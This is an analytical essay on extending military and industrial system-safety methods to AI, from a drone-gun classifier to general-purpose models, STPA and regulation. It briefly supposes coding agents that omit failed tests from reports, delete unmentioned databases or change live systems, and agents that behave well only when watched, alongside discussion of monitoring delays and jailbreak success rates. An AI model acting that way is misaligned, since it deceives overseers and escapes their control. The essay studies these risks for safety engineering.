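Suppose the Army wants a gun to protect a base from small drones. A camera watches the sky, and an image classifier (a neural network trained on labelled pictures) assigns each flying object to one of four classes: hostile drone, friendly drone, bird or crewed aircraft. The Army is considering two designs. The cued gun draws a red box on a screen around any object classified as a hostile drone, and an operator decides whether to fire. The automatic gun has the same camera and classifier but fires at whatever is in the red box.

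The programme's safety team starts by identifying hazards. It has to consider the hardware, the software, the people who use them, the intended use and the operating environment, along with accident records from similar systems. It might notice that a distant helicopter flying straight at the camera looks a lot like a quadcopter, or that a tired operator may look only at the box and not at what is inside it. The intended use matters because the team can list what flies near an army base, but couldn't make a similar list for a model without a specified use.

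The standard defines a mishap as unintentional, so shooting down a friendly helicopter is a mishap but shooting down a hostile drone is not. The gun can engage a friendly helicopter that the classifier has labelled a hostile drone, and the team enters this hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read.

### Rating the risk

The team next rates the severity of the possible mishap. *Catastrophic* means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10m. Shooting down a helicopter falls into this category. *Critical* covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1m to $10m. *Marginal* covers an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000. *Negligible* covers anything less severe.

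The team then rates the probability and reads the risk level from a matrix:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will occur several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely to occur sometime) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
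| Remote (unlikely, but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (safe to assume it won't occur) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Another level, *eliminated*, covers hazards that the designers have removed. A catastrophic hazard never ranks below Medium unless it has been eliminated.

Under the standard, numerical estimates are preferable to verbal ones where representative data exist. Suppose that friendly helicopters approach each gun 1,000 times during its life and that the classifier mislabels one approach in 200. That makes five wrong red boxes. If the operator catches 99% of them, the expected number of helicopters shot down is 0.05 per gun, so the chance of shooting one down is about 5%. In the example ranges in an appendix to the standard, a chance of 1% to 10% is Probable, so the risk is High.

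An analyst using only the verbal definitions could fairly call a 5% chance "unlikely, but possible", which is Remote, and the risk would drop to Serious. The standard therefore requires each programme to record the numerical definitions it uses. It also describes each probability level separately for a single item and for a whole fleet. If each gun has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident, a fleet of 500 has a 39% chance of at least one.

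A more serious limitation for advanced AI is that the severity scale rates both one death and ten thousand deaths as catastrophic, and does the same for a $10m loss and a $10bn one. This matters little when the worst plausible accident is the loss of a helicopter and its crew, but the matrix would put a computer worm that could spread to millions of machines in the same severity category. A programme can adopt a different matrix with formal approval, and a developer of frontier AI would need one.

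### The order of mitigations

MIL-STD-882E ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective. For the cued gun, the options might be:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link can't shoot down a helicopter, although it also can't stop a drone that flies without a link.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe. Ammunition that destroys itself after 800 metres would put fewer helicopters within reach.
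3. Add an engineered safety device. An interlock could block the trigger whenever a friendly transponder replies from the direction of the target.
4. Add a warning device, such as a buzzer that sounds when radar shows an object too large to be a small drone.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The Army could train operators to tell helicopters from drones and order them to check through binoculars before firing.

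Under the standard, programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Training can never justify rating a hazard as eliminated, however good it is. The standard's order of preference for safety measures is not absolute, because a programme has to reduce risk only "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". If the Army has decided that it needs a gun, for example, the programme cannot avoid the gun's hazards by choosing a jammer instead.

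This ranking places human oversight lower than most discussions of AI do. Telling an operator to double-check the red box is a procedure, so it belongs to the weakest group. The interlock is a better safeguard because it works even when the operator is tired.

Suppose the Army installs the interlock and it stops 99% of the remaining wrong shots. If its failures are independent of the operator's, the chance of shooting down a helicopter falls from 5% to about 0.05% per gun. The appendix rates that probability as Remote, which lowers the risk to Serious. But if the operator catches only 80% of the wrong boxes instead of 99%, the chance is about 1% even with the interlock, and the risk is High again.

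The programme must then verify that the mitigations are in place and validate that they work, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. For the interlock, the Army could fly a helicopter past an unloaded gun many times, from different directions and with the transponder working at different strengths. It could measure how well operators catch wrong boxes by showing them recorded approaches, though an operator who knows it's a test will probably pay closer attention than one at the end of a night shift.

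### A signature before the accident

Someone must accept any remaining risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to the more senior programme executive officer, and a High risk to the service's top acquisition official. A user representative about as senior as the official accepting the risk must also formally agree to any Serious or High risk. The government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system.

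This procedure assigns responsibility before any accident happens. If the gun shoots down a helicopter, investigators do not have to work out who should have known about the danger, because a named official has already signed a statement of the hazard and its estimated risk. In liability cases, by contrast, the parties may argue for years about what a company knew. The signature establishes who had the duty to decide, which makes it easier to assign blame, but it gives the helicopter crew's families no right to compensation.

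The working group treated this requirement as essential. US law requires federal agencies to use outside standards where practical, so in 2022 the group identified 31 that might replace MIL-STD-882E. Hales reports that only one, from the engineering society SAE International, was worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that standard, partly because it did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it.

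The procedure also has weaknesses. A manager who expects a senior official to refuse a High risk has a reason to estimate it as Medium, and the signature accepting the risk is only as informative as the estimate. The decision also includes a representative for the soldiers who will work beside the gun but none for the people in the next village.

An acceptance applies to a particular configuration of the system, and the programme may need several, such as one for a test firing and another when the gun enters service. If a new hazard turns up, or a known one proves worse than expected, someone has to accept the revised risk. The programme office must also watch for changes in the software, the users and the mission. Retraining the classifier on new pictures would be one such change, even if the gun's hardware stayed the same.

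### Why software gets rigour instead of a failure rate

The 5% estimate for the cued gun depends on the classifier's error rate of one in 200. But the classifier is software, and MIL-STD-882E calls the probability of software failure "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data.

Software fails differently from a physical trigger. A trigger's springs wear and its contacts corrode, and an engineer who has tested a thousand similar triggers can estimate how often the next one will stick. Software does not wear out. A conventional program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, so it fails in situations that its programmers got wrong. How often those situations arise depends on where people use the program. A navigation program may work perfectly for ten years and then fail on its first flight across the equator.

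The standard therefore sets the amount of checking according to how much harm the software could do and how much control it has. The amount of checking is called the *level of rigour*. For a catastrophic hazard, it works like this:

| Control category | What the software does | Criticality index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
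| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Needs someone else to complete the command, or informs a critical decision, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
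| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety information | 5 | None |

Less severe hazards need less work. Autonomous software has an index of 3 if it could cause only a marginal mishap, and 4 if it could cause only a negligible one. An index of 4 requires safety testing but no analysis.

The automatic gun is in category 1, because the classifier controls the weapon and nobody can intervene. The cued gun is in category 3 if the operator has to pull the trigger and redundant, independent safeguards, such as the transponder interlock and a separate radar, can catch a wrong label. But an operator who has three seconds to react and sees only the classifier's screen is not much of an independent check, so that version of the cued gun is probably in category 2, with the same index as the automatic gun.

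Both guns use the same classifier, but its category depends on what the Army has connected it to. This is a sensible way to treat software that many customers use for different things. It means the Army can know the classifier's category even though the developer who sells it can't.

The index does not measure risk, because a programme that finishes all the work for index 1 can be more confident in the software but still doesn't know how often it will fail. A programme that skips the work must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, and so on down, but MIL-STD-882E does not forbid the weapon. The manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or ask the appropriate official to accept the risk.

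### Applying the method to machine learning

The Navy's weapon safety office paid for a study of whether its engineers could do this work for machine learning. In the resulting paper, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) concluded that the engineers probably could not do it for functions that might cause a catastrophic mishap.

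Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, and one common technique is to check every condition in every decision. Suppose the interlock's program allows the gun to fire only if the transponder is silent, the target is slow and the operator has pressed the trigger. Testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes four tests, one with all three conditions met and three with a different condition unmet each time. If the programmer forgot to check the transponder, the program will wrongly allow the gun to fire in the test where only the transponder condition is unmet.

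The same technique reveals almost nothing about the classifier. Its program mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single picture may exercise nearly all of its instructions. Whether it recognises a helicopter depends on millions of numerical weights learned in training, and no line of code corresponds to "helicopter". Testers also cannot try every possible input, because even a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 2<sup>1024</sup> possible versions, a number with 309 digits.

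The difficulty extends beyond code to architecture and design. The study leaves open what analysing them would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. Its list of people with a stake in the problem includes a safety engineer who knows that nobody has a suitable set of tasks for AI, a soldier who assumes that the system is safe, and a programme manager who is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the risk.

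Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend making the AI function less important to safety, by lowering either the severity of the possible mishap or the software's control over it. They aim for category 3, the safest available when software could contribute to a catastrophic mishap. To work out how, they invented a system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Ordinary satellite navigation guides the robots most of the way, and an image-recognition network takes over near the end. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. Reaching category 3 is difficult because, as with the cued gun, the network may be the only part of the system that examines the picture, so nothing independent can check its result.

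For the gun, this advice means putting the strongest safeguards in conventional parts. Engineers can analyse the interlock's three conditions completely, and the interlock will block a shot at a helicopter with a working transponder regardless of the classifier's output. It won't protect a helicopter with a broken transponder, or a civilian light aircraft without a military one.

The Navy engineers also began to design tasks suited to machine learning. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out fourteen tasks across five stages of development, from requirements to testing. Green explains that each task gives developers questions for judging a function's safety and reliability. These questions could make reviews more consistent. But before signing, an official needs to know how much confidence to have in a classifier, and the questions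 do not show that even when developers have answered all of them.

### No specification to check against

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, identify a more basic problem. Engineers usually verify software by comparing its behaviour with a specification. The interlock has a one-sentence specification, but the nearest thing the classifier has to one is its training pictures and the score that its designers trained it to maximise. An engineer could write that the network must never label a picture of a helicopter as a drone, but checking this for every picture would require a precise definition of which pictures show helicopters, and the Army is using a neural network because nobody could write that definition.

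By then, researchers could prove that a neural network had certain properties for every possible input. They had done so for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are a few quantities such as distance and speed. Kroll and Berzins note that the method worked only for networks small by modern standards.

Unlike most software, a classifier has a measured error rate, because its developers test it on pictures they held back from training. Putting this figure in the matrix would not remove the need for levels of rigour, because the rate applies only to pictures like those in the test, and the average can hide the errors that matter most. If a test set has 9,900 pictures of drones and birds and 100 of helicopters, a classifier that gets every helicopter wrong and everything else right scores 99%. Kroll and Berzins recommend measuring errors separately for each group that matters,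 which requires knowing those groups in advance.

An enemy can also introduce objects that fit none of the classifier's four labels, such as a paraglider or a new kind of drone, and the classifier still has to pick one. Adding a "none of the above" label helps somewhat, but nobody can test it on every object that might appear. Kroll and Berzins concluded that AI was most promising in controlled environments, where engineers can say in advance what the system will encounter. Engineers can do this for a factory, but usually not for a battlefield.

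They also treat the operator as a doubtful safeguard. People who supervise automated systems often come to depend on them, lose practice or stop responding to alarms. In 2017 the trained crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* misread the ship's control system and collided with a tanker. This matters for the cued gun because its rating depends on how many wrong boxes the operator catches. A better classifier might make the operator worse at catching them, because someone who has seen a thousand correct red boxes has less reason to check the next one.

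Kroll and Berzins nevertheless think that system safety is probably the right framework. They would have programmes assume that the AI component will sometimes fail, and show that the rest of the system can detect the failure and has a backup. They would also require tests of whether operators can understand a failure in time to respond, and whether false alarms are rare enough for operators to take alarms seriously. They present the idea that existing methods are suitable as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

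The Air Force reached a similar view of the verification problem under a separate handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, which contains the airworthiness criteria its aircraft programmes must meet. *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (October 2022), from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, warned programmes that neural networks and similar software typically do not meet all of the handbook's expectations for verifying safety-critical software. It did not ban such software, but said programmes might need special architectures and a tailored set of criteria, and advised them to consult the Center's experts early. The two-page advisory leaves the content of those criteria to each programme.

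The Army could apply every step of MIL-STD-882E to the automatic gun and still learn little about the gun's main risk. The team would assign index 1, find that it could not usefully complete the code analysis, and record the software's contribution to risk as High. More money would not help much, because nobody knows how to do the missing work. A senior official would then have to accept or refuse a risk that the engineers could not measure. This is still better than having no procedure, because the official would at least know before deciding that the work was incomplete. The case for accepting the system would be stronger if the Army restored the operator, added independent safeguards, and tested whether the operator catches the errors.

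### What the Pentagon has added

New guidance has come mainly through rules on testing. The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, typical users operate a system under realistic conditions, so these tests could show how the gun's operators behave at night or when several drones arrive at once. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February 2025 and covers the testing engineers do while still building a system.

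Jin and Kapusta (2025) proposed a broader process for the Department, in which a programme would make specific claims about an AI system and support each with evidence. This process is not official policy. The testing manual and the guidebook are official, but neither replaces the software tables in MIL-STD-882E. A programme that uses a neural network in a weapon must still either get approval for its own version of those tables or use the ones the Department wrote in 2012.

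## Analysing hazards when a product has no fixed purpose

The Army's engineers could not see inside the drone gun's classifier, but they knew where the gun would stand, what flew over the base and who would pull the trigger. These make up the gun's *operating domain*, the stated conditions and uses for which engineers design and assess a system. A self-driving car's operating domain might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres an hour.

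Safety engineers need to know a machine's operating domain because the same machine poses different hazards in different places. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit how hard it can push. In a factory it mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the best safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before anyone comes near.

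One common method, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), depends on the product's stated use. A team examines each flow of material or information in a design using guide words such as "omission", "commission" (something happens that nobody intended), "too much" and "other than". Each guide word describes a departure from what the designers intended, so the team has to know that intent.

Engineers sometimes analyse a part before they know what it will go into. The car safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues warn from experience that this is hard even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor at each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and the analyst has to cover every possible arrangement, though for a motor there are only a few.

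### What a general-purpose model lacks

A general-purpose model, like the drone gun's classifier, has no full specification, but it also has no single task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, compare general-purpose models with AI that does one task, such as predicting which borrowers will repay. Developers can measure a loan model's error rate on past loans, just as the Army can measure its classifier's error rate on pictures. But developers train a language model mainly to predict missing words, and a hospital cannot tell from a good score on that task whether the model writes accurate discharge summaries. Tests of general abilities such as reasoning are often multiple-choice, and their scores are only weakly related to performance on real tasks.

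The Army can also choose and train the gun's operators, while almost anyone can use a chatbot. An AI product can change too, because a developer can replace the model overnight and a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) without telling the developer.

Some users also try to make the model fail, and they can try a thousand wordings until one works. Nobody does this to a relief valve. The drone gun does have adversaries, but few of them can practise on it. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to talk models out of their safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in some published tests, whereas traditional safety targets can be one dangerous failure in a million hours or fewer. They add that nobody can judge whether the higher figure is acceptable without knowing the use.

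Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe bases this on what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but the main limit on software is how much complexity people can understand, and designers easily exceed it. For safety-critical work, Dobbe would often prefer simpler, purpose-built models.

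That is sensible advice for many hospitals, but the slogan goes too far. Dobbe also argues that safety is a property of whole systems, never of a model by itself. If so, a general-purpose model cannot be unsafe by itself either, and a hospital might build a safe system around an unreliable one. Dobbe's own example is aviation, where weather forecasts are often wrong but flying is still safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

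### One model in three jobs

Suppose a company sells one language model to three customers. A letter writer uses it as a writing aid, a hospital uses it to summarise patients' records when they go home, and a software firm lets it run as an agent that edits code and executes commands. Applying the HAZOP guide words to each gives very different results:

| Guide word | Writing aid | Hospital tool | Agent with system access |
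|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a paragraph | Leaves out a penicillin allergy | Leaves a failed test out of its report |
| Commission | Invents a quotation | Adds a drug the patient doesn't take | Deletes a database nobody mentioned |
| Too much | Turns a note into an essay | Lists ten times the right dose | Starts a thousand copies of a job |
| Other than | Answers a different question | Summarises another patient's record | Changes the live system instead of the test copy |

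Suppose the model drops an important line from one summary in 1,000. Few letter writers would complain. But if a group of hospitals discharges 200,000 patients a year and a tenth of them have a serious drug allergy, about 20 will go home each year with the allergy missing from their summary.

The chance of catching a mistake also differs. The letter writer reads the letter before sending it. A doctor may sign the summary at the end of a long shift, and the pharmacist who relies on it may never see the full record. The agent's deletion takes effect before anyone reviews it.

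So the three customers need different safeguards, some of which require no change to the model. The hospital could have an ordinary program copy allergies straight from the record, so that they never pass through the model. The software firm could keep backups and deny the agent access to the live database.

### Regulating only the uses

In April 2024, while California was considering a bill to regulate the developers of large models, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, drew on differences like these to argue against holding a model's creator liable for every harmful use. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard argued that a creator can't prevent all such uses, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can't. If creators were liable, he argued, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools.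 He proposed that governments instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

Wang and colleagues also generally favour regulating how AI is used. A children's story, a legal brief and a piece of code raise different problems, so a rule for the model behind all three has to ignore most of what makes each one risky. Lawmakers then rely on things they can measure, such as the computing power used in training. A computing threshold could cover a harmless climate model and miss a small model that spreads misinformation.

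Companies can also design products to fall outside a law's technical definitions. European legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues say the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered.

Howard's comparison with a calculator is weaker. A calculator's maker can state exactly what it does, and a buyer can check. A hospital can't check a language model like this. If the model leaves out allergies, the hospital can work around the fault but usually can't repair it. A developer that runs its model as an online service can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which a calculator's maker can't do. Howard's argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because their developers lose that control on release.

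Regulating by sector also leaves gaps. A medical regulator can inspect the hospital, but no comparable agency oversees a software firm's coding agent.

### Duties for the developer and the deployer

McDermid and colleagues would involve both companies. They call traditional analysis *downstream safety*. It starts with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and traces it back to causes such as a stuck valve or a software error. Engineers then design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard.

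*Upstream safety* is the work developers of general-purpose models do before anyone has chosen a use for them. Developers test what a model can do, hire experts to attack it, and compare the results with capability thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues point out that these capabilities are not hazards in the traditional sense. They compare the capabilities to an aircraft engine that bursts and sends fragments through power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, a single event with consequences in many places.

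They want the two kinds of analysis to connect. Upstream researchers know general ways that models go wrong, such as when conditions differ from the training data. A downstream engineer would turn this knowledge into specific questions. For a car that learned to drive in France, the engineer would ask whether German road signs have the same sizes and meanings as French ones, and whether the car can read them from far enough away.

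The hospital example shows why a deployer needs the developer's help. Suppose the hospital adds a second model to check the summaries, and this checker would miss one in 100 allergies dropped at random. If its misses are unrelated to the first model's mistakes, one allergy in 100,000 goes missing. But two models trained on the same data may fail on the same cases, and then the rate could stay close to the first model's one in 1,000. Engineers call this a *common mode failure*, and the hospital can't rule it out without knowing how both developers trained their models.

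McDermid and colleagues would divide the regulators' work similarly. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency could assess AI that plans ships' voyages, but it lacks the powers and staff to examine the underlying model's effects outside shipping. A national AI regulator could advise the agency and handle events that cross sectors, such as booking systems for every kind of transport failing at once.

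Much of this is still at the research stage. McDermid and colleagues call their scheme for passing on types of failure speculative, and they think engineers could not do the analysis by hand at the scale and speed of AI. A developer might warn that its model sometimes leaves things out, but the hospital would have to measure its figure of one in 1,000 itself.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

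*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) offers an economic reason not to regulate deployers alone. Its model has a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts the AI for one use. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree how to split the revenue. If either company rejects the deal, both earn nothing. The developer builds the technology to safety level *a*, and the specialist raises it to a final level *b*.

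In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples and an equal split of revenue, the profits are

developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)².

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the cost of adding more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

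Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit (0.0049) doing all the safety work itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does no more than the law requires, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

Safety can fall further. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. The companies would avoid some of these falls if they saw the rule first and then chose the split that maximised their joint profit. At 0.38, giving the specialist 53% of the revenue is enough to keep the developer investing. But a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety even then. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, under any fixed split that gives both companies a share,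 some weak rule reduces safety.

If the regulator instead requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company's safety work increases the other's revenue, so both do too little without regulation. The law requires both to do more, which neither company could enforce through an agreement.

Kolstad and colleagues found that a lax minimum standard can increase care, but they modelled a single company facing lawsuits. Laufer and colleagues modelled two companies that share the work and face no lawsuits. A real deployer shares the work and also faces lawsuits, and neither model shows which effect would be larger.

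Laufer and colleagues assume that customers recognise safety and pay for it, which is more plausible for a hospital tool than for protection against a computer worm that would mostly harm other people. They also assume that the regulator can measure safety and always enforces the rule, and that the two companies' safety work is interchangeable. But a hospital can add checks around a model and usually can't retrain it. The effect still appears in a more elaborate version that adds performance as a second quality, but they did not test either version against a real industry.

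The model shows that a weak rule for deployers can do harm. It is not an argument against strict rules, because a minimum cannot backfire if it is at or above the level that would exist without regulation. However, a regulator rarely knows what that level is.

### Analysing the whole organisation

Leveson observes that accidents often happen when every part has worked as designed, so her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for failures of control in people and organisations as well as machines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that AI, too, can create a hazard while behaving exactly as its developers trained it to.

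Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The method has four stages, as Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets them out:

1. List the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. One of the six losses for the coding agent is losing human control over the company's code or infrastructure. One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match the model's abilities. Reversing the hazard gives a safety requirement: the safeguards must always match.
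2. Draw the control structure, showing who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. Here a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code.
3. Take each instruction and look for ways it could be unsafe. The safety team might never order the agent to stop. It might stop the agent halfway through a repair and leave the code broken, give the order too late, or let the agent restart too soon.
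4. Work out how each of these could happen. The order might come too late because a manager has to approve it first, or because the alert is waiting in a queue.

The late order is a realistic worry. Carlucci and colleagues found a 30-minute monitoring delay described in the published material. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time, even if the monitoring software worked perfectly and the safety team made no mistakes.

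One related method showed how a sound set of controls can weaken through ordinary use. For example, when the company upgrades its model, the monitors may still be tuned to the old one. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation along with its code, which makes them more likely to confirm the explanation than to check the code independently. A second related method showed that the public documents name someone who can widen a deployment before an audit but nobody who can narrow it.

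STPA partly solves the problem of the missing specification, because the analyst starts from losses and doesn't have to define every correct output. But the analyst still needs a defined operating domain. Carlucci and colleagues could draw their diagram because they chose one deployment, with a known workforce and codebase. The writing aid and the hospital tool would each need their own diagram, and the developer could not draw the one for the hospital tool without the hospital's involvement.

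There is some evidence that the method is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google judged in hindsight that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this concerned reliability, not injuries. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data, so they could not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and they chose not to rank them. An official deciding whether to accept a risk would get a useful list from STPA but no estimate of how large each risk is.

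### Old failures in new companies

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is much less novel than many people in the field believe. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, and AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of a model's accuracy. Kroll and colleagues object to an industry that treats good test scores as proof of safety, much as Nader objected to one that blamed crashes on drivers and roads.

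They draw on past disasters to identify six mistakes that organisations keep making. Managers underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, keep everyone in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and they blame the operator when it fails. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, the risk department's test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

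Some AI failures fit this pattern and can be understood without a new theory of intelligence. Developers of an American healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed the problem with this measure. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver.

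Kroll and colleagues also answer the objection that AI is too complex and changes too fast for traditional methods. Large internet services are also complex and change constantly, yet they rarely go down, partly because of a practice called site reliability engineering. In this practice, a company sets an "error budget" in advance. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and once a service has used up those minutes, the company postpones new launches.

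This is good evidence that organised safety work can succeed despite constant change. But an outage is obvious within minutes, engineers can usually reverse it, and the company itself loses money. If an allergy is left out, nobody may notice until a patient reacts to a drug.

Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that it is still an open question whether Leveson's approach needs changing for AI, since developers specify AI systems largely through examples instead of written rules. This is a substantial exception to the claim that AI is not very novel.

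### What traditional methods were not built for

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as distinct from the risk in particular systems that contain it. They say that Nick Bostrom, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, wrongly treat AI as an alien technology that needs a new kind of safety. Those who defend the idea point to new capabilities, misuse and loss of control.

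The designers of a pump decide what it can do, but AI developers often discover what a model can do by testing it after training. A hospital that uses a model for discharge summaries could analyse the hazards of that use flawlessly and never learn that the model can also help someone design a pathogen. If anyone finds that ability before release, it will probably be the developer.

An analysis that looks for departures from what the user intended also fails to catch misuse, because a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has done what its user wanted. Wang and colleagues note that making biological or chemical weapons has traditionally required expertise, restricted materials and coordination, and that general-purpose models could lower the expertise barrier.

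Loss of control is even harder to analyse with the older methods. Engineers multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards because a valve is no more likely to stick when the alarm is broken. If an AI agent behaved well under observation but badly when monitoring was weak, past failure rates would be a poor guide. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of how controls gradually weaken assumes nobody is deliberately working against them. They also reject numerical risk estimates for loss of control, partly because there has been no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate.

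System safety is still useful despite these objections. Armies and computer security engineers have always planned for intelligent opponents, and an STPA diagram can include an agent that gives harmful commands for any reason. A company would have to fix the hazards that Carlucci and colleagues found in everyday monitoring and review even if its model were not scheming. But Kroll and colleagues are too quick to dismiss hypothetical dangers, since they themselves partly attribute past disasters to organisations having too little imagination about what could go wrong.

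Even Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at the model itself as a last resort, but only if rules about uses are impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rules on the model outweigh the harm they do. Help with biological weapons is a strong candidate for such rules, because terrorists will not comply with requirements to register as deployers or submit hazard analyses.

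## Numerical risk targets and what testing can show

A hospital that knows its AI summaries leave out one serious allergy in 1,000 still has to decide whether that is safe enough. Nuclear regulators, aircraft makers and chemical companies often answer such questions with a number, like a maximum chance of death per year. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, did much of the early thinking about where these numbers should come from.

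### What risks people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr argued in 1969 that society finds by trial and error an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, accident statistics should reveal that balance. Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their value to people. People seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those they didn't choose. The acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

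Otway and Cohen (*Revealed Preferences*, 1975) fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio separated them. The involuntary data consisted of four points, and one of those, natural hazards, had no benefit figure. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that the output of the utility industry suggested a value of no more than about $100.

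It is still plausible that people deserve more protection from risks they did not choose, though the factor of 1,000 has much weaker support. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice has chosen to rely on it, but a patient whose hospital uses one to write summaries usually hasn't.

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper limit on risk of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. The proposed design target was much lower, to leave a margin for error, since engineers could only estimate a plant's risk from its design. Starr also wanted to give benefits to people living near a reactor, counting those benefits as a cost of running it. Unlike damages, they would compensate people for bearing a risk even if no accident ever happened.

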